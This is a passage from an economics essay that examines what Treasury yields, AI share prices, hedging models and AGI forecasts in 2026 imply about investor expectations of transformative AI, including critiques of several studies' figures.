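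Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, argue that faster growth makes the government's debt safer. The government has to repay its debt from future primary surpluses, the amounts by which tax revenue exceeds spending on everything except interest. Revenue rises with growth because people earn more and move into higher tax brackets, but most spending doesn't. The cost of Medicare depends on how many people turn 65, and Congress sets the discretionary budget each year. By the Congressional Budget Office's rules of thumb, if productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points slower for ten years, the government would lose $572 billion in revenue and save only $43 billion in mandatory spending. Faster growth would do the reverse, so investors should pay more for Treasury bonds when there is good news about AI.

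Some of their figures are inconsistent. They estimate that an extra 0.1 points of growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of the debt, about 4%, and lower yields by about 70 basis points if investors fully took it into account. Near the end of the same article, the fall in yields for the same scenario is 101 basis points. They also say in one place that a 1% rise in GDP raises revenue by 1.07%, and in another by 1.53%. The higher value fits the budget office's figure better. Ten years of growth that is 0.1 points slower leaves GDP about 0.55% lower on average, so the office's $572 billion loss implies total revenue over the decade of about $68 trillion with the higher value and $97 trillion with the lower one. The first is closer to current revenue, which is a little over $5 trillion a year.

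The argument still holds despite these discrepancies because it requires only a tiny change in beliefs. Kung, Lustig and Paron report that the ten-year yield fell by 6.6 basis points in the three days around each of 17 model releases, the sample in an earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper. With either of their estimates, investors would have had to raise their growth forecasts by less than a hundredth of a percentage point per release, which is much easier to believe than the numbers from the formula. One weakness is that the calculation assumes the government will run deficits for the next thirty years. The whole value of the debt therefore depends on surpluses after 2055, which the three economists chose to match today's price. They also admit that Congress may give away the extra revenue, as it did with tax cuts in 2001 and 2003.

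If investors thought US government debt was becoming safer, insurance against a default should have become cheaper. Andrews and Farboodi looked at five-year credit default swaps, which provide this insurance, and found no strong pattern around the releases. This is only mild evidence against the fiscal explanation, because most investors think the government is more likely to let inflation erode its debt than to default outright, and the swaps don't pay out for inflation.

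### Open and closed models

All the models in the main sample are closed-weight, meaning outsiders can use them but not download them. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) adds open-weight models, which anybody can download, modify and run. It covers 47 releases from late 2022 to August 2025, 24 closed and 23 open, with the open ones mainly from Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. Over a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, long-term Treasury yields fell by roughly ten basis points for closed models and rose by roughly ten for open ones. Across all 47 releases, the effect was about zero.

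If yields fell in response to AI in general, the difference between open and closed models is hard to explain, because they are much the same technology. Björkegren checked whether something else accounted for the difference. Open models tend to be less capable, and many are Chinese, but neither a model's performance nor its country of origin mattered much. The direction in which the Metaculus forecast moved, which is the split that Andrews and Farboodi rely on, didn't matter much either.

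Björkegren offers several explanations. Investors may think that the gains from closed models will go to a few technology firms, while those from open models will spread more widely. If so, closed releases would be worse news for the ordinary saver who buys bonds, which fits Maresca's account. Open models may also encourage firms of all kinds to borrow to build their own systems, which would raise interest rates. Or the pattern may be an accident of a small sample. He says that the rise around open releases is harder to distinguish from the general trend in yields than the fall around closed ones, and the windows for 47 releases overlap even more than those for 30. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek to their own list, yields still fell around the "faster" dates, but the result was less significant.

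### The long-run real rate since 2020

Christensen and Rudebusch criticize windows of 31 or 61 trading days for including a lot of unrelated news, and instead use three-day windows, from the day before a release to the day after. They argue that investors with money at stake have good reason to work out quickly what news means. Their list of AI releases matches Andrews and Farboodi's through September 2025, except that they correct the release date of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash from 30 January 2025 to 11 December 2024.

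Christensen and Rudebusch study r\*, the balancing interest rate. Nobody can observe it, so they use four statistical models of bond prices to estimate the average short-term real rate that investors expect between five and ten years ahead. The models strip out the term premium, the extra return investors demand for holding long bonds. All four estimates bottomed out in 2020 or 2021 and then rose by about a percentage point, mostly before the end of 2023. To find out which news was responsible, they added up only the changes on the days around three kinds of event.

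| Days counted, from the low point to September 2025 | Average change in r\* | Range across the four models |
|---|---|---|
| All days | +116 basis points | +96 to +147 |
| Days around 52 items of budget news | +23 | +17 to +34 |
| Days around AI releases | −28 | −23 to −35 |
| Days around Federal Reserve meetings | −23 | −6 to −39 |

The budget news includes cost estimates for new laws, surprise votes and election results. Christensen and Rudebusch deliberately made the list long, so their estimate that it accounts for one-fifth of the rise is probably too high. AI releases account for none of the rise. The declines are spread fairly evenly over the releases, and three of the four are statistically significant, though two only at the weaker 10% level.

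Multiplying the average daily change by the number of days gives a fall of about 63 basis points in the real yield for years five to ten around AI releases, and a fall of 23 to 35 in r\*. So roughly half of the fall in the yield, or a little less, came from investors expecting lower interest rates in the long run. The rest came from changes in the premium they demand for holding long-dated inflation-linked bonds. Christensen and Rudebusch note that the fiscal explanation works through such premiums and not through r\*, so it could explain only part of the fall.

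The bond manager PIMCO, in *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates*, looked at forward rates around large model releases since 2023 and also concluded that investors had lowered their estimates of r\*. PIMCO, Christensen and Rudebusch, and Andrews and Farboodi studied many of the same events, so their results agree but are not independent. Christensen and Rudebusch call the rise in r\* a puzzle and suggest looking at global causes, such as trade barriers and geopolitical tension, because r\* seems to have risen in many countries.

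### The rise in 2026

These studies of model releases all end by December 2025, and yields have risen steeply since then. The ten-year Treasury yield was 4.03% on 23 February 2026, according to the Federal Reserve data in YCharts' *10 Year Treasury Rate*. In early October it reached 5.34%, its highest since 2002, and the thirty-year yield reached 5.69%, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). By 3 December the two yields had fallen to 5.07% and 5.42%, according to Yicai's *美债价格在非农前夜冲高回落* (2026), a Chinese market report.

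Real yields also rose. The ten-year real yield was 2.36% on 13 July, according to the Treasury data in YCharts' *10 Year Real Treasury Rate*. By 2 December it was 2.91%, up 1.06 percentage points from a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026).

**Inflation.** The ordinary ten-year yield rose by 0.96 points over the same year, less than the real yield, so investors expect no more inflation than they did a year ago. The gap between the two yields, called breakeven inflation, is now about 2.1%. *Is It Real?* (2026), by the economist Menzie Chinn, similarly shows that most of the rise in the ten-year yield since late February was in real rates.

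Inflation may still have raised yields indirectly, because the Federal Reserve raises interest rates to fight it. At the start of December oil cost $95.75 a barrel and traders expected at least three rate increases by the end of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Yield Hits 5.07% as Nvidia Gains Fade After Hours* (2026). The two-year yield, which mostly reflects expected Fed policy, had risen 1.34 percentage points in a year, more than the ten-year yield. PIMCO's analysts, in *AI Financing Needs Do Not Override Cyclical Drivers of Yield*, also attribute the rise that began in late February mainly to expectations about the Fed. If they are right, most of that rise has little to do with beliefs about the 2030s and 2040s. AI could still have a small part, since economists at Barclays, cited in a Reuters column, think its demand for electricity and raw materials may push up long-term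 inflation.

Jacob Manoukian of JPMorgan Private Bank thinks investors may be starting to expect a productivity boom from AI, as Yasmin (2026) reports in *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise*. Strategists at the Dutch bank ING attribute about a fifth of the recent rise in long-dated yields to AI. Of that fifth, they attribute about 70% to expected productivity growth and 25% to borrowing by AI companies. They see inflation and government deficits as the main causes of the rise.

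Even if ING is right, the AI it describes is not transformative. The ten-year yield rose by 1.31 points between February and the October peak. A fifth of that is 0.26 points, of which 0.18 is due to productivity. Those 0.18 points correspond to growth 0.09 percentage points a year faster if γ is 2, or about 0.35 points faster using Chow and colleagues' estimate of 0.53 from 89 countries. ING's strategists also note that the ten-year real yield reached 4% during the dot-com boom, well above its present level.

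**Borrowing by technology firms.** Companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta sold almost $220 billion of bonds between January and mid-August, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025, according to *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026). These bonds compete with Treasury bonds for buyers. *AI Bond Boom Lifts US Treasury Yields, AMRO Analysis Finds* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes an event study of the effect on Treasury yields by economists at AMRO, which monitors the economies of East and Southeast Asia. The study covered 14 bond sales by five large technology firms between January 2023 and October 2026. On the days the firms announced the sales, the ten-year Treasury yield rose by 3.8 basis points more than on other days, and the real yield by 3.1.

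If none of these increases reversed, 14 announcements would add about 53 basis points to yields over nearly four years. AMRO's economists think the true effect may be larger, because investors often anticipate big bond sales. But companies choose when to sell bonds, and they may prefer days when investors are optimistic and yields are rising anyway. Analysts at the index company MSCI, in *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026), expect the competition with Treasury bonds to weaken. Investors have begun to demand a higher return from the technology firms, so the firms' bonds are becoming a less close substitute for Treasuries.

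The AMRO result and the studies of model releases are compatible. News that AI companies want to borrow raises yields, because it means more demand for savings, while news that AI works better than people thought has lowered yields.

**Government deficits.** In *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?* (2026), the economist Robin Brooks used national data on saving and investment to argue that the budget deficit is the main cause of rising yields. He later added that corporate borrowing is far below its level in the technology boom of the early 2000s, whereas public borrowing is large by historical standards. The federal deficit is about 6% of GDP this year, or $1.9 trillion. Christensen and Rudebusch's result is partial evidence against his view, since budget news explained only a fifth of the earlier rise in r\*. But r\* excludes the term premium, and investors who worry about the government's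 finances would demand a higher one.

### The November sell-off as a test

Shares in AI companies fell sharply in the first week of November 2026, after the midterm elections, as investors worried about stricter rules for data centres. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, treats the week as a natural experiment. He reasons that if the AI boom had been holding long-term yields up, yields should have dropped when investors began to doubt the boom.

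On 6 November the government reported 165,000 new jobs, 95,000 more than forecasters expected. The two-year yield rose by five basis points, more than it usually does after a surprise of that size. Brooks thinks it would have risen less if investors believed that growth depended on AI and that AI was in trouble. He also found that two-year and ten-year yields fell during the week, but the 10y10y forward rate did not. This is the rate that bond prices imply for ten years of lending that starts in ten years. He concludes that long-term yields are high because investors worry about the government's debt.

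Brooks writes that the sell-off had essentially no impact on yields, which is too strong. The ten-year yield fell from 4.95% on 3 November, in Treasury data reported by EconoTimes' *U.S. Treasury Yields Ease as 10-Year Rate Stands at 4.9167%* (2026), to 4.84% by the end of the week, in Federal Reserve data. The two-year yield dropped by 12 basis points in a single day, to 4.46%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *2-Year Treasury Yield Drops 12 Basis Points to 4.46% After Jobs Data* (2026). The headline links this drop to the jobs report, but it probably happened on 5 November, the worst day for AI shares. The Federal Reserve publishes its figures a day late, and Brooks reports that the two-year yield rose after the jobs report.

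So his case depends on the forward rate, and an earlier scare gave a different result. In *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*, Yardeni (2026) describes how worries about AI pushed the ten-year yield down by nine basis points and the thirty-year yield down by ten on 15 October, even though two reports that day showed higher inflation than expected, which would normally have raised yields. The implied rate for years ten to thirty must therefore have fallen by about ten basis points too.

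The November news may also have had little effect on long-term rates. Stricter rules for data centres would delay spending over the next few years, which would mainly affect short and medium-term interest rates. Someone who expects AGI in the 2030s might not change their view of lending between 2036 and 2046. The forward rate could then stay the same whether AI or the deficit had raised it.

Yields fell on some of the worst days for AI in 2026, although they had also fallen around good news about AI in the previous three years. When share prices drop, investors move money into Treasury bonds for safety and expect the Federal Reserve to raise rates less, both of which lower yields within hours. The releases Andrews and Farboodi studied had no consistent effect on share prices, so these responses are unlikely to explain the falls in yields they found.

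## What do share prices say, and can shares serve as a hedge?

Share prices are an imperfect guide to beliefs about AI, though they look more direct than government bond prices because a shareholder owns part of a company's future profits. Someone who is sure that AGI is coming may still refuse to pay much for a particular AI company. A competitor could win the profits, or a government could tax them heavily or seize the company. The money might also be of little use by the time it arrives, in which case *m* in the pricing rule is low.

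Suppose a share will be worth 100 next year if AGI does not arrive. If AGI does arrive, the company has an even chance of beating its competitors, which makes the share worth 1,000, or of losing to them, which makes it worthless. Leaving out interest, three investors with very different beliefs would each pay 140:

| Investor | Chance of AGI | Gains left after tax or seizure | Value of a dollar after AGI (1 = same as without AGI) | Price |
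|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubts that AGI is near | 10% | All | 1 | 140 |
| Expects AGI and abundance | 60% | Two thirds | 0.5 | 140 |
| Fears displacement | 4.4% | All | 2 | 140 |

For the investor who expects abundance, the future without AGI adds 0.4 × 100 = 40 to the price, and the future with AGI adds 0.6 × 0.5 × 1,000 × ⅔ × 0.5 = 100. The doubter reaches the same price with a sixth of the probability of AGI, so a high share price does not show that investors think AGI is likely.

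AI can hurt even the companies that build it. Alphabet's shares fell 13% on 29 October 2026, their worst day on record, after the company reported slower growth in search advertising. Lang and Uberti (2026), in *The Week the Cracks in the AI Trade Grew Deeper*, partly attribute this to people using the AI mode of Google's own search engine.

Share prices may also respond to AI regulation. Shen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Opportunity, and Regulatory Uncertainty*, measured companies' exposure to AI by how often managers and analysts used AI terms on conference calls. In the ten days after President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023, shares in the most exposed fifth of companies returned 1.84 percentage points less than shares in the least exposed fifth, after adjusting for market movements. After the launch of ChatGPT, they returned 1.49 points more. These are single events,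 so other news could account for part of either gap, but the results suggest that an executive order can affect these shares about as much as a famous technical advance.

### What AI investment implies about growth

If dividends grow at a constant rate *g* and investors require a return *r*, a share's price is its yearly dividend divided by *r* − *g*, so *g* is *r* minus the dividend yield. In May 2026 the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, cost about 94 times its yearly dividends, a yield of 1.06%. Wachter and Wachter estimated *r* by adding the 2.7% real yield on thirty-year TIPS to an assumed 5% of extra return for the risk of holding shares, and rounded the total to 8%. Subtracting the dividend yield gives real dividend growth of about 7% a year, forever.

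Most of this figure comes from the 5% extra return, which nobody can observe. If investors now accept only 3%, the implied growth is 4.6%. Companies also buy back shares, which makes dividends per share grow faster than total dividends. If they retired 2% of their shares every year, 7% growth in dividends per share would mean only about 5% growth in total dividends.

Wachter and Wachter's main estimate uses investment instead, so it reflects managers' expectations rather than shareholders'. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together invested $155 billion in 2022. Wachter and Wachter put the total for 2024 to 2027 at $2,452 billion, using company forecasts for 2026 and their own estimate for 2027. They assume that a quarter of AI equipment wears out each year, so if the $155 billion invested in 2022 only replaced worn-out equipment, the firms must have owned $620 billion of it.

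In the model, a firm buys equipment until the last dollar spent just earns its cost, so the amount it wants rises in proportion to productivity. If productivity rises by a factor of *x*, firms replace the first year's wear, raise their stock of equipment from $620 billion to *x* times that amount, and replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years. The total cost is $2,452 billion if *x* is 2.7.

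A 2.7-fold rise in the AI sector's productivity raises total output by only 5.4%, because the sector began at about 3% of the economy. The paper's larger figures come from possible further booms of the same size in 2029 and 2030, each of which Wachter and Wachter give a 50% chance.

| Further booms by 2030 | Assumed probability | AI sector's share of output | Output added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
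| None ("moderate") | 25% | 8% | 5% |
| One ("transformative") | 50% | 19% | 20% |
| Two ("singularity") | 25% | 39% | 58% |

The investment data support only the first row. Wachter and Wachter chose 50% because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty, rather than estimating it from the firms' spending. For the years after 2030, they return to the S&P 500. A 4% yearly chance of another 2.7-fold boom makes the AI sector grow by 6.8% a year on average, close to the 7% from the dividend formula. This step attributes to AI the growth implied by the price of the whole index, including its retailers and banks.

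Even the first row holds only if AI firms have accurate expectations about their investments, which Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* identifies as the central assumption. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the spending could be a bubble, like the fibre-optic networks of the late 1990s, and that firms in a winner-take-all race may each build for a market that only one of them can have. To allow for the race, they repeated the calculation for each firm as if it expected to be the sole survivor. The required rise in productivity still ranged from 2.0-fold for Amazon to 6.1-fold for Oracle. The repeated calculation does not account for the possibility that all the firms are wrong about the technology.

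### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

The Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, reached a record on 6 October 2026. Three bouts of selling followed, and observers explained each differently.

The first came at the end of October, when companies reported their earnings. Alphabet reported slower advertising growth, and Amazon reported a sharp drop in free cash flow, the cash left over after investment. Intel's shares fell 29% in a day after it forecast that high memory chip prices, caused by the AI boom, would slow sales of personal computers for a long time.

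The Democrats' victory in the midterm elections set off the second sell-off. On 5 November the Nasdaq fell 5.5%, and an index of chip makers fell 12%. The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026) cites fears that the new majority and new state governors would delay data centre construction. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses could affect about 30% of the American data centre capacity planned for 2028. Investors also worried about higher interest rates, which make it harder for smaller firms to borrow, and about the return on money already spent. AP's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) adds that critics had been calling AI shares a bubble.

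On 4 December the Nasdaq lost another 2.4% and closed at 24,187, a little below its level after the November fall. According to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026), OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, no higher than two months before and nearly 20% below its target. Nvidia fell 7.8% after a report that it would miss the deadline for its quarterly accounts, a day after senators questioned its chief executive about the suspected diversion of its chips.

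Journalists explain a fall in prices after it has happened, and when several causes coincide, nobody can tell how much of the loss each one produced. The pattern on 5 November does fit the data-centre explanation. The chip maker AMD fell 17% and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, fell 10%, while Amazon and Alphabet, which buy the chips, each fell 2.2%. But CoreWeave also relies heavily on borrowing, so fear of higher interest rates would have hurt it too.

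Of all these reports, the one on OpenAI's revenue is the most informative about demand for AI. The rest concern permission to build, borrowing costs, and problems at particular companies. An investor could have become more confident during the autumn that AGI was near and still have sold shares. CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq dropped 147 points, about half a percent, on 14 September after AI executives called for a slowdown. Such a call may mean both that AI is advancing alarmingly fast and that the companies will sell less of it.

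### Paying extra for protection

The investor in the first table who fears displacement pays 140 for a share despite thinking AGI unlikely. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, models this in *Hedging the Singularity*. Chen wrote only the preface and most of an appendix. AI agents drafted the rest from Chen's outline, and Chen picked the best of five drafts and corrected a handful of errors by hand. Chen warns in the preface that one of the paper's three propositions is wrong as written, but it isn't the one about share prices, and the pricing equations produce the ratios in the paper.

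The model has two groups. The first is a typical household, which earns wages and other income, buys publicly traded shares and sets their price. The second is the AI owners, who hold stakes that the household cannot buy, such as founders' shares and shares in unlisted companies. Some of the companies that will profit from AI do not exist yet, so nobody can buy shares in them.

Each year there is a small chance of a sudden leap in AI. In the main case, the leap makes total consumption 50% larger but halves the household's share of it, so the household consumes 75% as much as before (0.5 × 1.5). AI shares go from paying 15% of all dividends to 32%. Because total dividends also grow by 50%, the dividends on AI shares become 3.2 times as large, and those on other shares only 1.2 times as large.

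If γ is 4, a household that has lost a quarter of its consumption values an extra dollar about 3.2 times as much as before (0.75⁻⁴). AI shares therefore pay most when the household most needs money. If the yearly chance of a leap is 1%, AI shares trade at 26.5 times their dividends and other shares at 13.3 times. With no chance of a leap, both would trade at about 9.5 times.

Faster dividend growth explains part of that difference. If a dollar after the leap were worth no more than in an ordinary year, the same equations would give ratios of about 11.8 for AI shares and 9.7 for the others. So most of the extra price in Chen's case reflects the protection the shares offer. A risk of extinction makes that protection less valuable. If one leap in five killed everybody, the ratios would be 20.5 and 12.0.

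Wachter and Wachter reach the opposite conclusion about risk. In their model an AI boom makes the typical investor richer, so shares that do well in a boom pay out when investors need the money least, and investors demand a higher return for holding them. With a risk aversion of 3, that extra return rises by about three percentage points once AI dominates the economy, but by at most 0.6 points while the sector stays at its 2030 size. The two models disagree because the typical shareholder gains in this one and loses a quarter of their consumption in the other. Actual shareholders are richer than average and own more of the companies that would profit, which favours Wachter and Wachter's model. Chen's evidence is weaker. The Nasdaq has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but Chen concedes that earnings growth explains some of this.

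In Chen's model, the household loses a quarter of its consumption no matter how many AI shares it buys, so the model prices the hedge but doesn't measure how well it works.

### Transfers instead of shares

Since the household can't buy the stakes it would need, Chen proposes that the government tax the winners after a leap and pay the losers. Economists usually worry about how much money such transfers waste, but Chen argues that a large enough leap makes the waste affordable.

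Suppose the economy produces 100, of which households receive 70 and AI owners 30. Output then jumps tenfold, but households receive only 35, half of what they had, while the owners get 965. The government takes 30% of the owners' share, or 290, and wastes 27% of that. The remaining 211 goes to households, raising their income to 246, or 3.5 times the original. The owners keep 675, more than 22 times what they started with.

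The arithmetic is right, but the plan works only if a government can collect 290 from people who now control nearly the whole economy. They might move abroad or use their wealth to change the law. Chen suggests designing the transfers in advance, which would help with the law but would not reduce these people's power.

Chen also argues that people without protection may try to block AI that would benefit them on average. In one example, a household with a 70% chance of gaining from a leap would still permanently give up 1% of its consumption to prevent one. This household is extremely cautious (γ is 10), and Chen warns that the proposition behind the example holds only if there is no extinction risk.

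### A government that buys AI shares

A government could also buy AI shares as a hedge before displacement occurs. For example, a government with yearly revenue of 100 might get 60 of that from taxes on wages. If displacement cuts wages by 20% and wage tax receipts fall in proportion, it loses 12. If it had earlier bought AI shares for 6 and they tripled to 18, the gain of 12 would cover the loss.

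| Outcome | Wage taxes | Share price | Gain or loss on shares | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement, and listed firms gain | −12 | Triples | +12 | 0 |
| Displacement, but unlisted firms gain | −12 | Rises 50% | +3 | −9 |
| AI disappoints | 0 | Halves | −3 | −3 |
| AI disappoints badly | 0 | Falls 80% | −4.8 | −4.8 |

In the second row, the hedge covers only a quarter of the loss, again because of basis risk. Workers lose their wages whoever owns the AI that replaces them, but the government's shares rise only if it owns the right companies.

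The losses in the last two rows look small, but they would come when falling share prices were also reducing other tax revenue. Bivens, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, calculates that if American shares fell from 40 to 30 times earnings, households would lose about $10 trillion. If people spend two cents less for each dollar of share wealth they lose, as is usually estimated, their spending would fall by about $200 billion. AI shares are therefore a hedge against displacement, but they would add to the losses in an investment bust.

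The table also makes the hedge look better than it is, because it covers only one year. If wages stay 20% lower, the government loses 12 every year, but the shares triple only once. A fund that earns 3% a year after inflation would need 400 to replace 12 a year. To end up with 400, the government would have to borrow 200, twice its yearly revenue, invest it in shares, and repay the loan after the shares triple. For the US government, 200 corresponds to more than $10 trillion, about a quarter of all the shares that American households own. If AI disappointed and the shares halved, the government would lose a full year's revenue.

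Governments already have a cheaper hedge than buying shares. A tax on profits gives them a claim on every company in the country, listed or not, at no upfront cost. The claim is worth most in countries where AI companies are based. A country that imports its AI would lose wage taxes at home while the profits grew abroad, so it has the most reason to buy foreign AI shares.

### Households and foundations

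By the same calculation, shares are an impractical hedge for an ordinary worker. Someone who expects to lose $25,000 a year for ten years would need to gain $250,000, for example by putting $125,000 into shares that then triple. The people with the most to lose from displacement have far too little saved to do this.

Shares may suit a charitable foundation better, because it can choose when to spend. Suppose a foundation has $100 million and works on AI safety. It thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will advance very fast, in which case each dollar it spends will do three times as much good. AI shares would triple in that case and halve otherwise, so on average they return the same as cash. Measured in millions of dollars of spending at its normal effectiveness, the foundation's expected good is 0.2 × 100 × 3 + 0.8 × 100 = 140 with cash and 0.2 × 300 × 3 + 0.8 × 50 = 220 with shares. Donors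 call this mission hedging.

A foundation worried about AI can use AI companies' shares as a hedge only if it can sell them and spend the money before the danger passes or becomes irreversible. Research that takes ten years is hard to speed up in the last two. Buying newly issued shares also gives money to the companies whose work worries the foundation, and its staff may find it harder to criticize a company whose shares fund their grants.

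### What changes when AI laboratories list

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It sold about 980 million shares at $83 each in the largest listing on record, and they closed at just over $97 (Stan 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). OpenAI plans to follow in 2027. Any investor could already buy into Google's AI laboratory through Alphabet shares, though these also include the advertising business.

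Anthropic's listing lets the public buy some of the stakes that Chen's household could not. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the company was worth more than $2 trillion when its share price briefly reached $114.99. The shares on sale were therefore only 5% or 6% of the company so far. More will reach the market as insiders sell. Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*, writes that staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day.

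Anthropic set aside up to 20% of its offering, or about $16 billion, for individual investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). That is four cents for every $100 of shares that American households already own. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that week that demand for AI shares far exceeds supply. Chen's model would predict such demand, but ordinary optimism would also produce it, and Altman has an interest in describing demand as high because he hopes to sell OpenAI shares next year.

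If Chen is right, each new listing should lower the extra price that investors pay for other AI shares, because it gives them a closer substitute for the stakes they want. For the government in the example, a listing makes the case in the second row of the table less likely, but it can't help with companies that don't exist yet.

The listed shares are not cheap, however. Anthropic's revenue was $16.2 billion in the first half of 2026, against $4.6 billion in all of 2025. At the first day's closing price, the company was worth about $1.7 trillion, roughly fifty times its yearly revenue at the first-half pace. For the shares to triple, it would have to be worth about $5 trillion. The shares gain when AI earns the company more than investors expected. If investors already expect AI to replace many workers, wages could fall as predicted while the shares barely move.

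## If markets and forecasters disagree, which should be believed?

On 2 December 2026, the US government could borrow for ten years at 2.91% after inflation. Three weeks earlier, a group of AI forecasters had given roughly even odds that AI would beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If they are right about the date, and such AI kills everyone or makes everyone so rich that money stops mattering, ten-year bonds are far too expensive.

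### The forecasts and their definitions

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*). They mean AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. Their estimates of the chance that AI beats top experts at virtually everything before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

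A METR report did most to change their minds. METR estimated that Anthropic's AI progress was about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. The forecast rests on an uncertain number, since METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. AI Futures Project's dates have also moved before. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one member's median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028.

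Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, sets a lower bar with "minimal AGI", which can do the mental tasks that most people typically do. His "full AGI" covers the whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories. He gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, and expected full AGI three to six years later. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* reported in November 2026 that his provisional estimate was now 65%.

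Around mid-2026, the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of a "general AI system" was November 2030. To qualify, a system must hold a long conversation that judges cannot tell from a human's, pass expert exams, write programs and assemble a model car from instructions. The median for a "weakly general" system, which needs no robotic skill, was September 2027.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May, uses the strictest definition. AI must outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such AI existed.

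| Forecaster | What has to exist | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Legg | AI that can do most people's typical mental tasks | 65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus | AI with conversation, exam, programming and assembly skills | 50% by November 2030, 75% by October 2036 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI better than 90% of professionals at affordable cost | Median 2050, if it comes before 2100 |

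Differences in definition explain only part of the gap. The AI Futures Project's definition is about as demanding as the survey's, yet its dates are about twenty years earlier. Timing may explain a little more, since the survey came half a year before METR's report.

The recent record favours the people who predict early dates. The survey also asked experts to predict the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The median answer was 3.4 hours, and on 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters, people with the best records in geopolitical forecasting, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts also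 underestimated it, and AI company leaders slightly overestimated it. But this record covers what AI can do, while bond prices depend on economic growth and human survival, and nobody has a record of forecasting how AI will affect those.

### The case for the market

Under the efficient-market hypothesis, an asset's price already reflects all public information, so nobody can expect to beat the market consistently. Every forecast in the table is public. A trader who believed the forecasts of early AGI could short long-dated bonds, borrowing and selling them in the hope of buying them back later at a lower price. Others would do the same until the price had fallen far enough to remove the expected profit. These traders would profit as soon as other investors began to take early AGI seriously, without having to wait for AGI itself.

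A short seller's profit would be large. A ten-year inflation-linked bond that makes a single payment of $100 costs $75.06 at a yield of 2.91%. If investors came to see a 35% chance that money would be worthless by 2036, and would otherwise want a return of 1%, they would pay only $58.84, and the short seller would gain 22% of the original price. If they saw a 65% chance, the gain would be 58%.

Chow and colleagues made a similar estimate for the whole market in 2023. Private investors held about $17 trillion of US government bonds, whose value fell by roughly 4% for each percentage point that yields rose. A three-point rise would therefore cost bondholders about $2 trillion, and hedge funds work hard to find pricing errors much smaller than that. Slightly more than half of the loss would fall on bonds with over ten years to run.

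Chow and colleagues support their trust in markets with examples. In one, the economist Armen Alchian noticed after hydrogen bomb tests in 1954 that a lithium producer's shares had risen 461% while those of companies producing other candidate metals were flat. He worked out that the bomb contained lithium, which the government had kept secret. But those prices could reflect a fact that somebody already knew, and nobody yet knows when AGI will arrive. Chow and colleagues list how well markets forecast over long periods as a question for future research.

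The covid pandemic is a closer comparison. American share prices began to crash on 20 February 2020. In the comments under the forum post, one reader thought this was three weeks ahead of the press, while another remembered friends stocking up on supplies on 6 February. Even if the second reader is right, the market was only a few weeks late, whereas bond traders have missed something much bigger for almost four years if the AI Futures Project is right.

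The case for believing markets also depends on a correct model of what the price should be. Eugene Fama pointed out in 1970 that nobody can test whether a market is efficient without also assuming such a model. In Maresca's newer model, AI enriches shareholders and frightens wage earners into saving. If traders expect this, yields could stay low in an efficient market even with AGI a year away. So even someone who fully trusts bond traders may not be able to tell from yields what they expect of AI.

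### What a yield of 2.91% can hold

One conclusion depends less on the model, because a bond is worth nothing in any future where everyone is dead or money is useless. At a real yield of 2.91%, a dollar of constant purchasing power in ten years costs about 75 cents. If investors otherwise value that dollar as much as a dollar today, they will pay 75 cents for it only if they see a 25% chance that money will be worthless by 2036.

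Investors usually want some interest even without a chance of extinction or abundance, so that chance explains only part of the 25-cent discount. It is therefore at most about 25%, as long as the rest of the interest rate is not negative.

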